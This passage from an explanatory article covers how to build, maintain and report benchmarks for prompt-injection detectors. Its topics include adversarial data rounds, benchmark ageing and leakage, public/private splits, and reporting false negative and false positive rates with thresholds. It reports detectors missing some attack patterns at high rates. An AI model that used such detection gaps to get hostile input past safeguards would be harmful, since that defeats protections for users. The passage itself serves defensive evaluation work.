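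People may also fool a model less often in later rounds because they run out of ideas. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports that, across 20 rounds, the fooling rate stayed roughly constant when the target model never changed and fell when the researchers kept updating it. So most of the fall probably came from better models.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that in a simplified version of this process, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds, and that label errors make the problem worse. Real projects may not stall at that point, but the proof is a reason not to assume that a tenth round will help as much as the first.

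The email company should keep each round as a separate test and record which detector version the attackers faced. If it merges the rounds, it can no longer tell which attacks were included because a particular version missed them.

### How benchmarks age

A benchmark stops being useful once nearly every model does well on it. Kiela and colleagues cite GLUE, a set of language tests that its creators expected to be too hard for existing methods. Models reached the top of its scale within a year. *Dynatask* (2022) describes an extension of Dynabench that lets a benchmark's owners revise it when this happens.

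Safety benchmarks also age because attackers change their methods. A classifier can then have a low FNR on an old test whose attacks hardly anyone still uses. The test is still useful as a regression set, since attackers may return to an old method, but the FNR on it is no longer a good estimate of current risk.

Leakage into training data is harder to notice. Once a company publishes its attacks, other developers may train on them or on texts generated from them. Their classifiers may then do well on the test only because of that training. The test sets Sangfor released for its self-updating classifier carry the same risk.

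The company can check for this by publishing a random half of its attacks and keeping the other half private, with all variants of an attack in the same half. Suppose a new classifier misses 3 of the 100 public attacks and 15 of the 100 private ones. A difference that large would occur about once in 200 tests if the classifier had no advantage on the public half. Training on the public half is then a likely explanation, though the company should first check that the two halves contain the same patterns.

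Outsiders can't check the labels in the private half, so an independent reviewer should examine them. The company also has to run the test itself, and if the classifier is a hosted service, the vendor receives every private attack. After a few such tests, the private half may no longer be private, and the company should publish it and collect a new one.

Correcting a benchmark also changes its results. For example, if the company kept only one of the 16 copies of a template among its pattern-C attacks, the FNR would fall from 52.5% to 24% with no change to the detector. Each correction therefore needs a new version number and a list of what changed. To compare results across versions, the company can rerun an old detector on the new version and see how much its FNR changes.

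### What a published result should state

This is how the company might publish the result for its original detector. The figures come from the running example, with a few invented additions:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Email detector 2.3, with 512-token windows |
| Benchmark | Version 1.0, September 2026, policy 1.4 |
| Threshold | 0.50, fixed before the test |
| FNR, pattern A | 4 of 100: 4% (2% to 10%) |
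| FNR, pattern B | 5 of 60: 8.3% (4% to 18%) |
| FNR, pattern C | 21 of 40: 52.5% (37% to 67%) |
| FPR, ordinary emails | 36 of 1,800: 2% (1.4% to 2.8%) |
| FPR, near-matches | 27 of 180: 15% (11% to 21%) |
| Origin of the attacks | 140 live emails and 60 from testers; no generated variants |
| Selection | Includes caught attacks and failed attempts; all weights are 1 |
| Known overlap with training data | None |
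| Unreadable outputs | None |

The threshold and FPR belong next to every FNR. In one of Fomin's comparisons, his probe caught 66.7% of indirect attacks and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. But the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts at that threshold, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4%. Fomin therefore also compares the classifiers at equal FPRs. Such a comparison can be slightly too favourable if researchers choose the threshold on the same examples they score, a limitation Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge in their own comparison.

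An F1 score also depends on the share of attacks in the test. Goehausen and Sousa report that about 73% of their test samples are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84%. An F1 of 90% on such a test is only six points higher.

If the classifier is a language model, the entry for its settings should include the full prompt. Fomin used a Llama model as a judge and tried four versions of its instructions. The share of indirect attacks it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. Young found that the accuracy of the smaller ShieldGemma varied between 49% and 69% across seven prompt formats.

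Unreadable outputs need an entry because researchers have to count them somehow. In the same experiment with prompt formats, one of Nvidia's guard models gave no readable verdict for 13% to 21% of inputs. If the surrounding software lets such inputs through, as Braintrust's sample code does, a test that excludes them will understate the whole system's FNR.

Readers who know the origin of each attack can redo the analysis. They can remove the attacks that came from detector A's misses and see whether the ranking changes. If they know each attack's date, they can also leave out attacks older than a classifier's training data. The company can publish this information even for attacks whose text it keeps private.
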